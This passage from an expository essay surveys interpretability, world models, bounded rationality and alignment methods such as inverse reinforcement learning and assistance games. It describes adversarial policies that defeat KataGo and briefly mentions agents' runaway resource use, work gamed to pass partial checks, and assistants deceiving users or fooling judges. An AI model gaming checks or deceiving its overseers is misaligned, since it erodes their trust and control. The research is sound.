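Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons that seemed to combine unrelated concepts. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made it a standard example. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that he and others misread the neuron.

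Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a pointed V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay two weeks later to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature.

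He makes a similar argument about language models. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. For the more recent model Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

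A random sample of 500 should be accurate to within about four percentage points, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still mix concepts. One example is a neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Each term is reasonably related to the next, but the first and last have little in common. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures are not comparable.

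The standard view, that networks store features in combinations of neurons, has also had problems. It implies that researchers should be able to list these combinations, but by 2024 and 2025 different teams were producing different lists for the same network, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

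But a network could have single-meaning neurons and still use superposition. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons that read from and write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so many of the neurons' directions have to overlap. Cammarata's evidence against the arbitrary mixing of concepts within a neuron therefore does not refute the explanation of scaling laws, which depends on overlap in the residual stream.

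Directions can also overlap when a network has more dimensions than it needs. In the 2026 experiments on separate tracking, Shai and colleagues found that contexts that call for similar predictions have similar activations, because their belief states are close together. Overlap alone is therefore not evidence that a network is short of dimensions.

### How accurate a world model has to be

Richens and colleagues studied an agent's behavior instead of its activations, asking how accurate its world model must be if it can reach a wide range of goals. Their theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, where every state is reachable from every other. It assumes that the agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random.

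A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to this depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Anyone who can see what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

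The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the maintenance robot has to turn a bolt 50 times, and each turn frees the panel with some probability. The robot reaches its goal if it presses button A first and at most 44 turns succeed, or if it presses button B first and at least 45 succeed. A good robot presses the button for the likelier outcome. An observer can vary the cutoff to find where the robot's choice switches. If it switches at around 45 successes, the probability must be around 45/50, or 90%.

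For a goal depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. The error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, for a transition with a probability of 0.5. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error is at most √(0.0198/45), or about 0.021. That bound is about twice the probability, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.03. Guaranteeing an error of no more than half the probability would take a goal depth of about 880.

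The theorem therefore allows a capable agent to leave rare events out of its world model, and the agent may perform just as well without them. An event with a 1% chance at each attempt has about a 60% chance of not happening in 50 attempts. An agent that treated it as impossible would still choose the better side of every bet about 50 attempts. It would fail on bets about 1,000 attempts, in which the event is almost certain to happen.

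An agent whose goals are always one step away may not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose optimally even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

Real agents often fail completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, researchers trained agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals of every depth. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities, and the average error fell in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

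*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world's state and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate must be below one half, and the guarantee is weaker. With a goal depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 for a probability of 0.5. For a probability of 0.01, it rises from 0.021 to about 0.087, almost nine times the probability.

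### Local rules and coherent models

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that a world model is encoded in an agent's choices. The agent may not use such a model to plan, and its network may not contain one in a tidy form. Several experiments suggest that networks can predict well using a collection of local rules that each work only in some situations.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. Almost every turn the networks suggested was possible. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained many streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets.

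Checking whether each step is legal is a weak test of a world model. In Connect Four, players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that ignores the board will make legal moves for most of the game. Vafa and colleagues therefore also compared whole routes. A predictor should treat two routes alike if they end at the same intersection and are heading for the same destination, because the same continuations are possible from there. The networks often treated such routes differently.

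These errors mattered when the networks had to handle unexpected detours. For a network trained on shortest routes, random detours on about 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds. The share fell much less for a network trained on random drives through the city.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they studied added numbers using many local rules rather than a general procedure such as carrying digits. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as the answer lying in a certain range or leaving a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the scores of all the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer usually gets the highest total.

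In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The law of gravity implied by its answers made no physical sense and changed with the data they used. Ehrlich and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Pereira and Zuidema in which networks fail to maintain a world model that researchers can find in the networks' activations.

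These results are compatible with the theorem, which applies only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, including long and unusual ones. The networks did not meet this condition; the route planner, for example, failed after a few detours. If someone added local rules until the planner could handle every detour and destination, its choices would contain all the information in a correct street map, even if no part of the network looked like one. Similarly, a set of arithmetic rules that always gave the right answer would encode addition.

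A network's model can also be nearly exact in one respect and fall short of coherence in another, depending on what the training data covers. Mess3 has three hidden states, and every short sequence of its letters appears often in training, so a network that tracks the belief state wrongly soon makes errors that training can correct. New York has thousands of intersections, and a network trained only on shortest routes gets almost no training in recovering from wrong turns, because those routes contain hardly any. An error in its map of the surrounding streets can therefore survive training.

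## How limited computation shapes decisions and errors

Even an agent with an accurate world model has to decide how much to compute with it before acting. Herbert Simon suggested satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it.

Suppose a buyer inspects used machines one at a time. Each machine is worth between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and each inspection costs 0.02. A buyer who holds out for at least 0.95 gets a machine worth 0.975 on average, but needs about 20 inspections, which leaves a net gain of 0.575. A buyer who accepts anything above 0.8 gets 0.9 on average after about 5 inspections, which leaves 0.8, the highest average net gain of any aspiration level.

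The calculation works only if the buyer knows how the values are distributed. It also keeps the buyer's method fixed and adjusts a single number. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian proposed comparing every method an agent could use.

### The best program for a given machine

Let M be a machine and L(M) the set of all programs it can run. Let E be the environments the machine may face, each with a probability, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in them. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest value in the set:

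l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L(M)

An ideal agent is also defined by a maximum, but over all possible rules for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on M could carry out in time. According to Russell and Subramanian, a chess program that searches to the end of the game would take perhaps 10^50 times too long to choose the ideal move, so it would lose on time. By contrast, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 10^20,000,000 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules. The computer can run that program by definition, although nobody knows which one it is.

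Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has three ways to read an address:

| Method | Time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | 80% |
| B | 3 seconds | 90% |
| C | 10 seconds | 95% |

If the next letter always arrives after 5 seconds, the best program runs only B. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, B alone finishes in time for 70% of letters and sorts 63% of all letters correctly. Running A first and then B sorts 78% correctly, because the machine can use A's answer if the next letter arrives before B finishes. A machine with unlimited speed would not need A, because B would always finish in time.

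According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some philosophers hold that real agents should come as close as they can to an ideal agent. Under bounded optimality, closeness to the ideal has no value in itself. A chess program that finds the ideal move in 95% of positions but gives away its queen in the rest will score worse than one that finds the ideal move in 60% and otherwise plays a move almost as good.

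Even a small change to the machine can change which program is best, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine, however hard the problems become. They construct programs that meet these standards only for simple machines that run ready-made decision procedures one after another. For most machines, finding the best program is far harder than making any one of that program's decisions.

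### When to stop thinking

A less ambitious approach is to improve one decision at a time. Beginning in the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action that uses resources. Its value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the loss from using those resources. The agent should stop computing when no available computation has a positive value.

Suppose the maintenance robot can fetch an engineer, who fixes the machine half the time, or attempt the repair itself. It knows nothing about its own chance of success and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its average estimate is also 0.5. If it acts now, its expected utility is 0.5 either way.

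The robot could first simulate one repair attempt. If the simulated attempt succeeds, the robot's estimated chance of success rises to 2/3, and it should attempt the repair. If the simulated attempt fails, the estimate falls to 1/3, and it should fetch the engineer. Both results are equally likely, so its expected utility after simulating is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2, or about 0.583. The simulation is worth running if the utility lost by running it is less than 0.083.

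Now suppose the engineer succeeds 70% of the time. One simulated success would raise the robot's estimate only to 67%, so no single simulation can change its decision. A robot that looks only one step ahead would therefore run no simulations. But two successes in a row (probability 1/3) would raise the estimate to 75%. A robot that runs a second simulation only if the first succeeds gains an average of 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.017, and runs an average of 1.5 simulations. Simulating is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for each simulation is less than about 0.011.

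Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the one-step rule never keeps thinking when stopping would be best, but it often stops too early. They also prove limits on how long an agent should think. If the engineer's chance is λ and each simulation reduces the robot's utility by c, the robot should run at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 22 when λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01.

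Some decisions have no such limit. If the robot knows that its own chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, and simulated successes and failures stay nearly level, another simulation can always be worth running. The robot may then use more computation on the decision than the decision was worth. It has made no mistake, because each time it chose whether to run another simulation, the computation it had already used could not be recovered.

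An agent can also learn a lot from a computation that is useless for its decision. If the engineer succeeds 90% of the time, finding out whether the robot's own chance is 10% or 40% cannot change the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) works out when the information gained from a computation matches its value for the decision, and points out that in tree search a computation may matter mainly because it makes further computations possible.

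Even rough estimates of these values can help. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used them to choose which positions an Othello program should examine. The program soundly beat a standard search program with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions.

But estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and so is deciding whether to make the estimate, which leads to a regress. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asks what could make it rational to stop this regress, as people do every day. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that continuing the regress past every finite level gives a consistent model in which the agent takes the option it perceives as best. This answers the objection that theories of limited rationality contradict themselves,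 but it doesn't help an agent that has ten seconds to decide.

In practice, agents cut the regress short. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that choosing computations optimally is intractable, but that some thought about what to compute is better than none. A bounded-optimal agent avoids the regress because it runs a fixed program that includes a rule for when to stop. A designer, evolution or a training process still has to find a good rule, but the agent can then use it for many decisions.

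### A price on information

An agent that stops early will sometimes choose the worse option. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offer a formula for how often. Their agent starts with habits, p₀(x), the probability that it would choose action x without thinking. It moves to new probabilities p(x) that maximize

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

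The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent's choices have moved from its habits, and 1/β is the price of moving. The best probabilities are

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators for all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If there are two actions with utilities 1 and 0, the agent chooses the better one this often:

| β | No habitual preference | Chooses the better action 10% of the time by habit |
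|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

As β grows without limit, the agent approaches an ideal one that never errs. At β = 1, an agent with no habitual preference does better if it sometimes errs. Always choosing the better action would give it a utility of 1, but subtracting the computation penalty of 0.69 leaves only 0.31. If it chooses the better action 73% of the time, its average utility is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.11, which leaves 0.62.

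Ortega and Braun derive a logarithmic measure of the resources needed to settle on an outcome from three assumptions: the resources depend only on the outcome's probability, are greater for less likely outcomes, and add up over successive steps. The same logarithm appears in Landauer's principle, and they illustrate it with the work needed to compress a gas.

However, the amount of information in a choice may be a poor measure of the computation behind it. Suppose one button is correct if a large 3-SAT formula has a solution, and another is correct if it has none. Going from even odds to certainty takes just one bit of information, but the agent may need an enormous number of operations to find out which button is correct. The choice formula describes how an agent that trades utility against information should divide its errors among its options, and it implies that errors causing large losses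 of utility are rare. At β = 1, an agent with no habitual preference between two actions should choose one that is worse by 10 units of utility only about once in 22,000 choices.

### Anchoring and the cost of adjusting

Psychologists have used similar trade-offs to explain biases in human judgment. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. This pull towards a starting number is called anchoring.

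Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argued in 2018 that anchoring can be a sensible use of limited time. In their model, people start from the anchor and improve their estimate through a series of small adjustments, each of which takes effort. Suppose an estimate starts 20 units away from where unlimited thought would take it, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and the effort of each adjustment is as undesirable as one unit of error. The first adjustment removes 4 units, but the eighth would remove only 0.84, so it is best to stop after seven, 4.2 units short. If the effort were twice as undesirable, it would be best to stop after four, 8.2 units short.

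Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this in two experiments that varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. The model does not by itself explain why people would start from a number on a wheel.

Lieder (2020) calls the general approach resource rationality. It compares a person with the best mind that a brain with limited resources could run, much as bounded optimality compares a program with the other programs its machine can run.

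Critics object that a theorist can explain almost any bias this way by choosing suitable penalties. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued in 2020 that limits on computing are far from a complete explanation of human error, and that the approach conflicts with much of the experimental evidence. The anchoring experiments partly answer the first objection, because researchers changed the penalties and the bias moved in the predicted direction. The size of the bias is weaker evidence if researchers infer the penalties from the same behavior they want to explain.

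Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, avoided some of this freedom by directly measuring the benefits and downsides of thinking in over 12 million games. For each position, they compared the moves that the chess program Stockfish selected after a very shallow search and after a deep one. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves.

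In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when this benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely. Players also thought longer in positions that looked uncertain even when a deep search would not have changed the move, which is reasonable because they couldn't know that in advance. But within a game, time and benefit correlated only weakly, at around 0.1 to 0.2. The study shows that players spend more time where it helps, but it doesn't show that they spend the best possible amount.

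### Consistent choices and separate decisions

People also save effort by making related decisions one at a time. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the participants, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, an improvement of $10 in either case.

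Economists use the term narrow choice bracketing for making each decision without considering the others. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) found that narrow bracketing best described 68–78% of the people in its experiments, while 6–13% considered their choices together.

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) connects bracketing to computational limits. Suppose an investor has to pick one of two versions of each of 332 assets, which makes about 10^100 possible portfolios. If every dollar is worth the same to the investor, they can easily find the best portfolio by considering each asset separately and picking the version with the higher average payoff.

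Choosing the best portfolio can be as hard as 3-SAT if the value of a dollar depends on how many the investor already has. Suppose each variable in a 3-SAT formula is an asset with a "true" version and a "false" version, and the investor must pick one version of each. Each clause is an equally likely future, and each version pays $1 in the futures whose clauses it satisfies. If the investor needs $1 and has no use for more, the expected utility of a portfolio is the share of clauses it satisfies. Anyone who could always find the best portfolio quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

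Camara proves that something similar happens for every continuous utility function that treats the components of a choice as interchangeable, unless it has the form

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)

If P differs from NP, an agent that always maximizes the expected value of such a utility function in polynomial time must therefore behave as if it made each decision separately. An investor who cares only about total income would then have to be indifferent to risk.

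A second theorem covers components that are not interchangeable, such as a home, sunscreen and a winter coat, and allows limited interaction between them. For example, a consumer can plan what to wear in each possible location and then choose where to live. Camara proves that agents can make such choices efficiently. The proof that consistent agents can do no more depends on the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, by which 3-SAT takes exponential time even for programs that get extra information for each input size. This hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which was refuted in 2026, so it is false too. The conclusion may still be true, but it now needs a different proof. The theorem about interchangeable components needs only P ≠ NP.

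The result concerns agents that choose consistently from every possible menu, however large. An agent can memorize the best choice from any one menu. A program might also find the best choice 99% of the time and guess the rest of the time. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara argues that such a program is tractable but not rational in the usual sense, because expected utility theory requires the best choice every time. A bounded agent can therefore avoid bracketing if it accepts some inconsistency.

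Inconsistency may serve the agent better. In the 3-SAT example, an investor who flips a coin for each asset satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight ways to set a clause's three variables fails. Camara proves that for many goals, fast approximate methods can guarantee at least half of the best possible payoff, while no fast method that consistently maximizes some utility function can guarantee any fixed share of it. (This needs an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.)

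An observer who infers an agent's goals from its behavior can go wrong in two ways. If the agent chooses consistently, the utility function that fits its choices may describe its shortcut rather than its goal. For example, an investor who badly needs the first dollar may look indifferent to risk because their shortcut ignores it. If the agent instead pursues its goal well by approximation, no utility function will fit its choices exactly, and it may seem to have no stable goal.

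Observing more of an agent's choices doesn't always reveal how it makes them. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) proves that for some preferences, such as those that assign each good a fixed value per unit, making decisions separately or jointly always leads to the same choices. An observer then can't tell from the choices which method the agent uses, or how it would choose if its preferences changed. The same ambiguity affects attempts to infer human preferences from flawed choices.

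### Trained play and search

A program can play chess well without looking ahead if enough computing is done in advance. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers on about 15 billion chess moves. The chess engine Stockfish had searched for 50 milliseconds on each move to estimate the chance of winning, which adds up to about 24 years of computing on one processor. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, estimated the chance of winning for each legal move without looking ahead and played the move with the highest estimate. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

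This is amortised computation, since the network reuses the results of earlier searches in positions it has never seen. The network was still weaker than Stockfish, and it had trouble finishing games it had already won, because many moves had an estimated winning chance close to 100% and nothing favored the ones that would end the game. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish pick among the network's top moves in such positions.

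AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, was much stronger when it searched ahead than when it used its trained network alone. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. Search corrects the network's errors by examining positions that could follow a move, but it still relies on the network to evaluate the positions where the search stops.

### Blind spots in Go programs

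If the network misjudges a type of position that lasts for many moves, searching may not reveal the mistake in time. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

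The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. More search helped, but the attacker still won 72% of the time when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the method and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

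These errors do not fit Ortega and Braun's formula, in which an agent knows the utilities and rarely makes the worst mistakes. Losing a won game is about the worst mistake possible in Go. KataGo made it reliably because its estimate of the position was wrong, so a more careful choice based on that estimate would have been just as bad.

KataGo may have used its resources well despite these losses. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, so a program that used part of its capacity to handle them might have won fewer of those games. Bounded optimality is defined relative to a set of environments, and the attack changed the environment. The best program against ordinary opponents may lose to one that exploits its weaknesses.

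KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others. New attackers won 91% of games against the retrained KataGo, 81% against a version trained through repeated rounds of attack and defense, and 78% against a program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer. The defenses worked fairly well against the attacks used in training, but the attackers found other attacks that worked, including new variants of the ring.

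### What extra thinking buys language models

Language models can also compute more before they answer, by writing out their reasoning or by making several attempts. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero had learned to write much longer reasoning during training, and that its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, had risen from 15.6% to 71%. Training also improved the reasoning itself, so the gain was not due to length alone. *s1*, a paper published that month by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, isolated the effect of length by adding the word "Wait" whenever a trained model was about to stop. The model's score on the same contest rose from 50% to 57%.

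By 2026, developers were using far more computation on single problems. Sunehag describes how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of about 13 million each.

Extra attempts help most when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other wrong answers otherwise. Ten independent attempts will include a right answer 97% of the time, and a reliable checker can identify it. Without a checker, the model might choose its most common answer, and more attempts would then make it more likely to choose the wrong one. As with KataGo's search, extra computation cannot correct an error that many of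 the attempts share.

Checks that cover only parts of a task can also mislead. Sunehag notes that repeated testing and revision can produce work that passes every such check but is poor overall. For example, every passage of a story may be well written even though the story is not compelling.

Longer reasoning can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions that included irrelevant numbers. Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better, but were misled when a question resembled a well-known problem.

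Another 2025 study, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs and needs at least 2^n − 1 moves. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit.

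Critics replied that the longest solutions would not have fit within the models' output limits, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models that failed to list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi could write a short program that printed them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models can find the method. It does show that they did not reliably carry out a long calculation step by step in text, and did not always use more computation when a problem needed it.

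Developers can train models to judge when more reasoning is worthwhile. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) rewarded models for correct answers and penalized reasoning that did not improve them, following Russell and Wefald's value of computation. The trained models wrote 20–37% fewer tokens and did about as well on the tasks. Agents that work for hours face a larger version of this problem. Foster lists runaway resource use among their recurring failures, and notes that operating systems can cap what a program uses but cannot represent the value of letting it continue.

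## Alignment methods that assume ideal reasoners or ideal humans

An agent's shortcuts and blind spots make it hard to tell what it is trying to do. This matters for alignment because several methods learn a person's goals from their actions, and people make mistakes too.

### Learning goals from behavior

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and trains an agent to score well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 version assumes that the person acts optimally. If so, an observer who sees the person act in enough different situations can recover the reward function, except for differences that never affect a choice, such as doubling every reward.

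Many later versions assume noisy rationality, in which the person follows Ortega and Braun's formula with no habitual preferences. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's value to the person.

Noisy rationality allows for random slips but not systematic errors. If a chess player walks into the same trap in nine games out of ten, the formula with β = 1 implies that the player values walking into the trap about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than avoiding it. Watching more games only makes the observer more certain of this.

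Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep the problem goes. They describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns any reward function into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R), and different pairs can give the same result. For example, there are at least two explanations for someone who always takes tea instead of coffee:

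| What the person prefers | How the person chooses | What they take |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | takes the option they like most | Tea |
| Coffee | takes the option they like least | Tea |

The same reversal works for any behavior. For every possible reward function, some planner produces exactly the behavior the observer sees. More observation does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

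Preferring simple explanations, as Solomonoff's prior does, doesn't rule out the strange ones. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, since it adds little more than two minus signs. Other useless explanations are even simpler. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing. Each takes little more than a description of the behavior, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the behavior.

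Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is longer than these because it has to contain many facts about human error that the behavior does not determine. Penalizing explanations that take a long time to run does not solve the problem either, since the explanation in which the person wants nothing runs as fast as the behavior itself. An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore face the same ambiguity.

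### Adding assumptions about people

Researchers have responded by modeling human limits. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as overweighting the near future. A more general approach, based on resource rationality, is to assume that people use the best methods a limited brain can run. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

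They recommend adding explicit assumptions about which goals and errors are plausible. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake.

Looking inside an agent can also help an observer infer what it wants. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But the observer would first have to know which variables in the program represented cards.

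Asking Alice what she wants still requires assumptions, because her answer is also behavior. The observer has to make the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out learning goals from behavior and simplicity alone. The practical question is therefore how accurate the added assumptions have to be.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI act in the same world and share a reward function that only the person knows. The ideal assistant assigns an exact probability to each goal the person might have, knows how a person with that goal would act, and plans perfectly. It has a reason to watch the person and ask questions. It gains nothing by fooling them, because its reward depends on their actual goal rather than their opinion of its work.

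Helping a person without knowing their goal requires planning with hidden information, which is intractable in general. Earlier experiments had mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version based on the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant tries to help a person build a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. This version has more than 10^400 possible goals, far too many to consider one at a time.

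The house occupies a grid of 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air). The assistant's neural network estimates the probability of each type at each position, which takes only 11,000 numbers. These are enough to estimate the reward for placing a block, because the game scores each block separately. The network also predicts what the person will do next, and a tree search like AlphaZero's uses both predictions to choose actions.

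A standard learning method without these predictions built at most 7% of the house, even after the researchers adjusted it to help more. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so this is another case of amortised computation.

The assistant also needed a realistic model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared them with several models working alone:

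| Builder | Share of the house after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 42% | 95% |
| Model trained only to maximize reward | 97% | 100% |
| Model trained only to imitate people | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 44% | 91% |

The reward-maximizing model was much too fast and predicted people's individual actions poorly. The imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up and slowed it down. A model that combined imitation with search matched people well in both speed and individual actions, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

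In a study with new participants, that assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

The experiment shows that approximations can handle an enormous number of goals. It avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the researchers gave people their blueprints and so knew the goal behind every recorded action. Nobody has such a record of what people want from life or politics. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user who has a written task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have less incentive to deceive the user, but only if it could not fool the judge.

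### Values that depend on a person's own model

Even if an AI could separate people's goals from their errors, it might not be able to express those goals in terms of its own world model. In the 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people care about latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone may want strangers they will never meet to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing it. But happiness and people are variables in that person's world model, and an AI's model may contain nothing that matches them.

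In the essay, Wentworth deliberately treats the human as an ideal agent that updates by Bayes's rule and maximizes expected utility. The agent's model is too large to compute in full, so it works out each part only when needed. Its utility can therefore depend on things it will never think about, and one cannot infer from its choices how it values people it cannot affect.

Suppose a person who thinks about the Game of Life in terms of gliders wants as many of them as possible to survive. An AI that calculates every cell exactly doesn't need a variable for gliders. It could add one for the usual five-cell pattern, but it would then have to decide whether a glider survives a collision that destroys it and produces another. If the AI used the person's model instead, its predictions would fail wherever the person's understanding did. Sometimes the person's variable matches nothing at all, as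 when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

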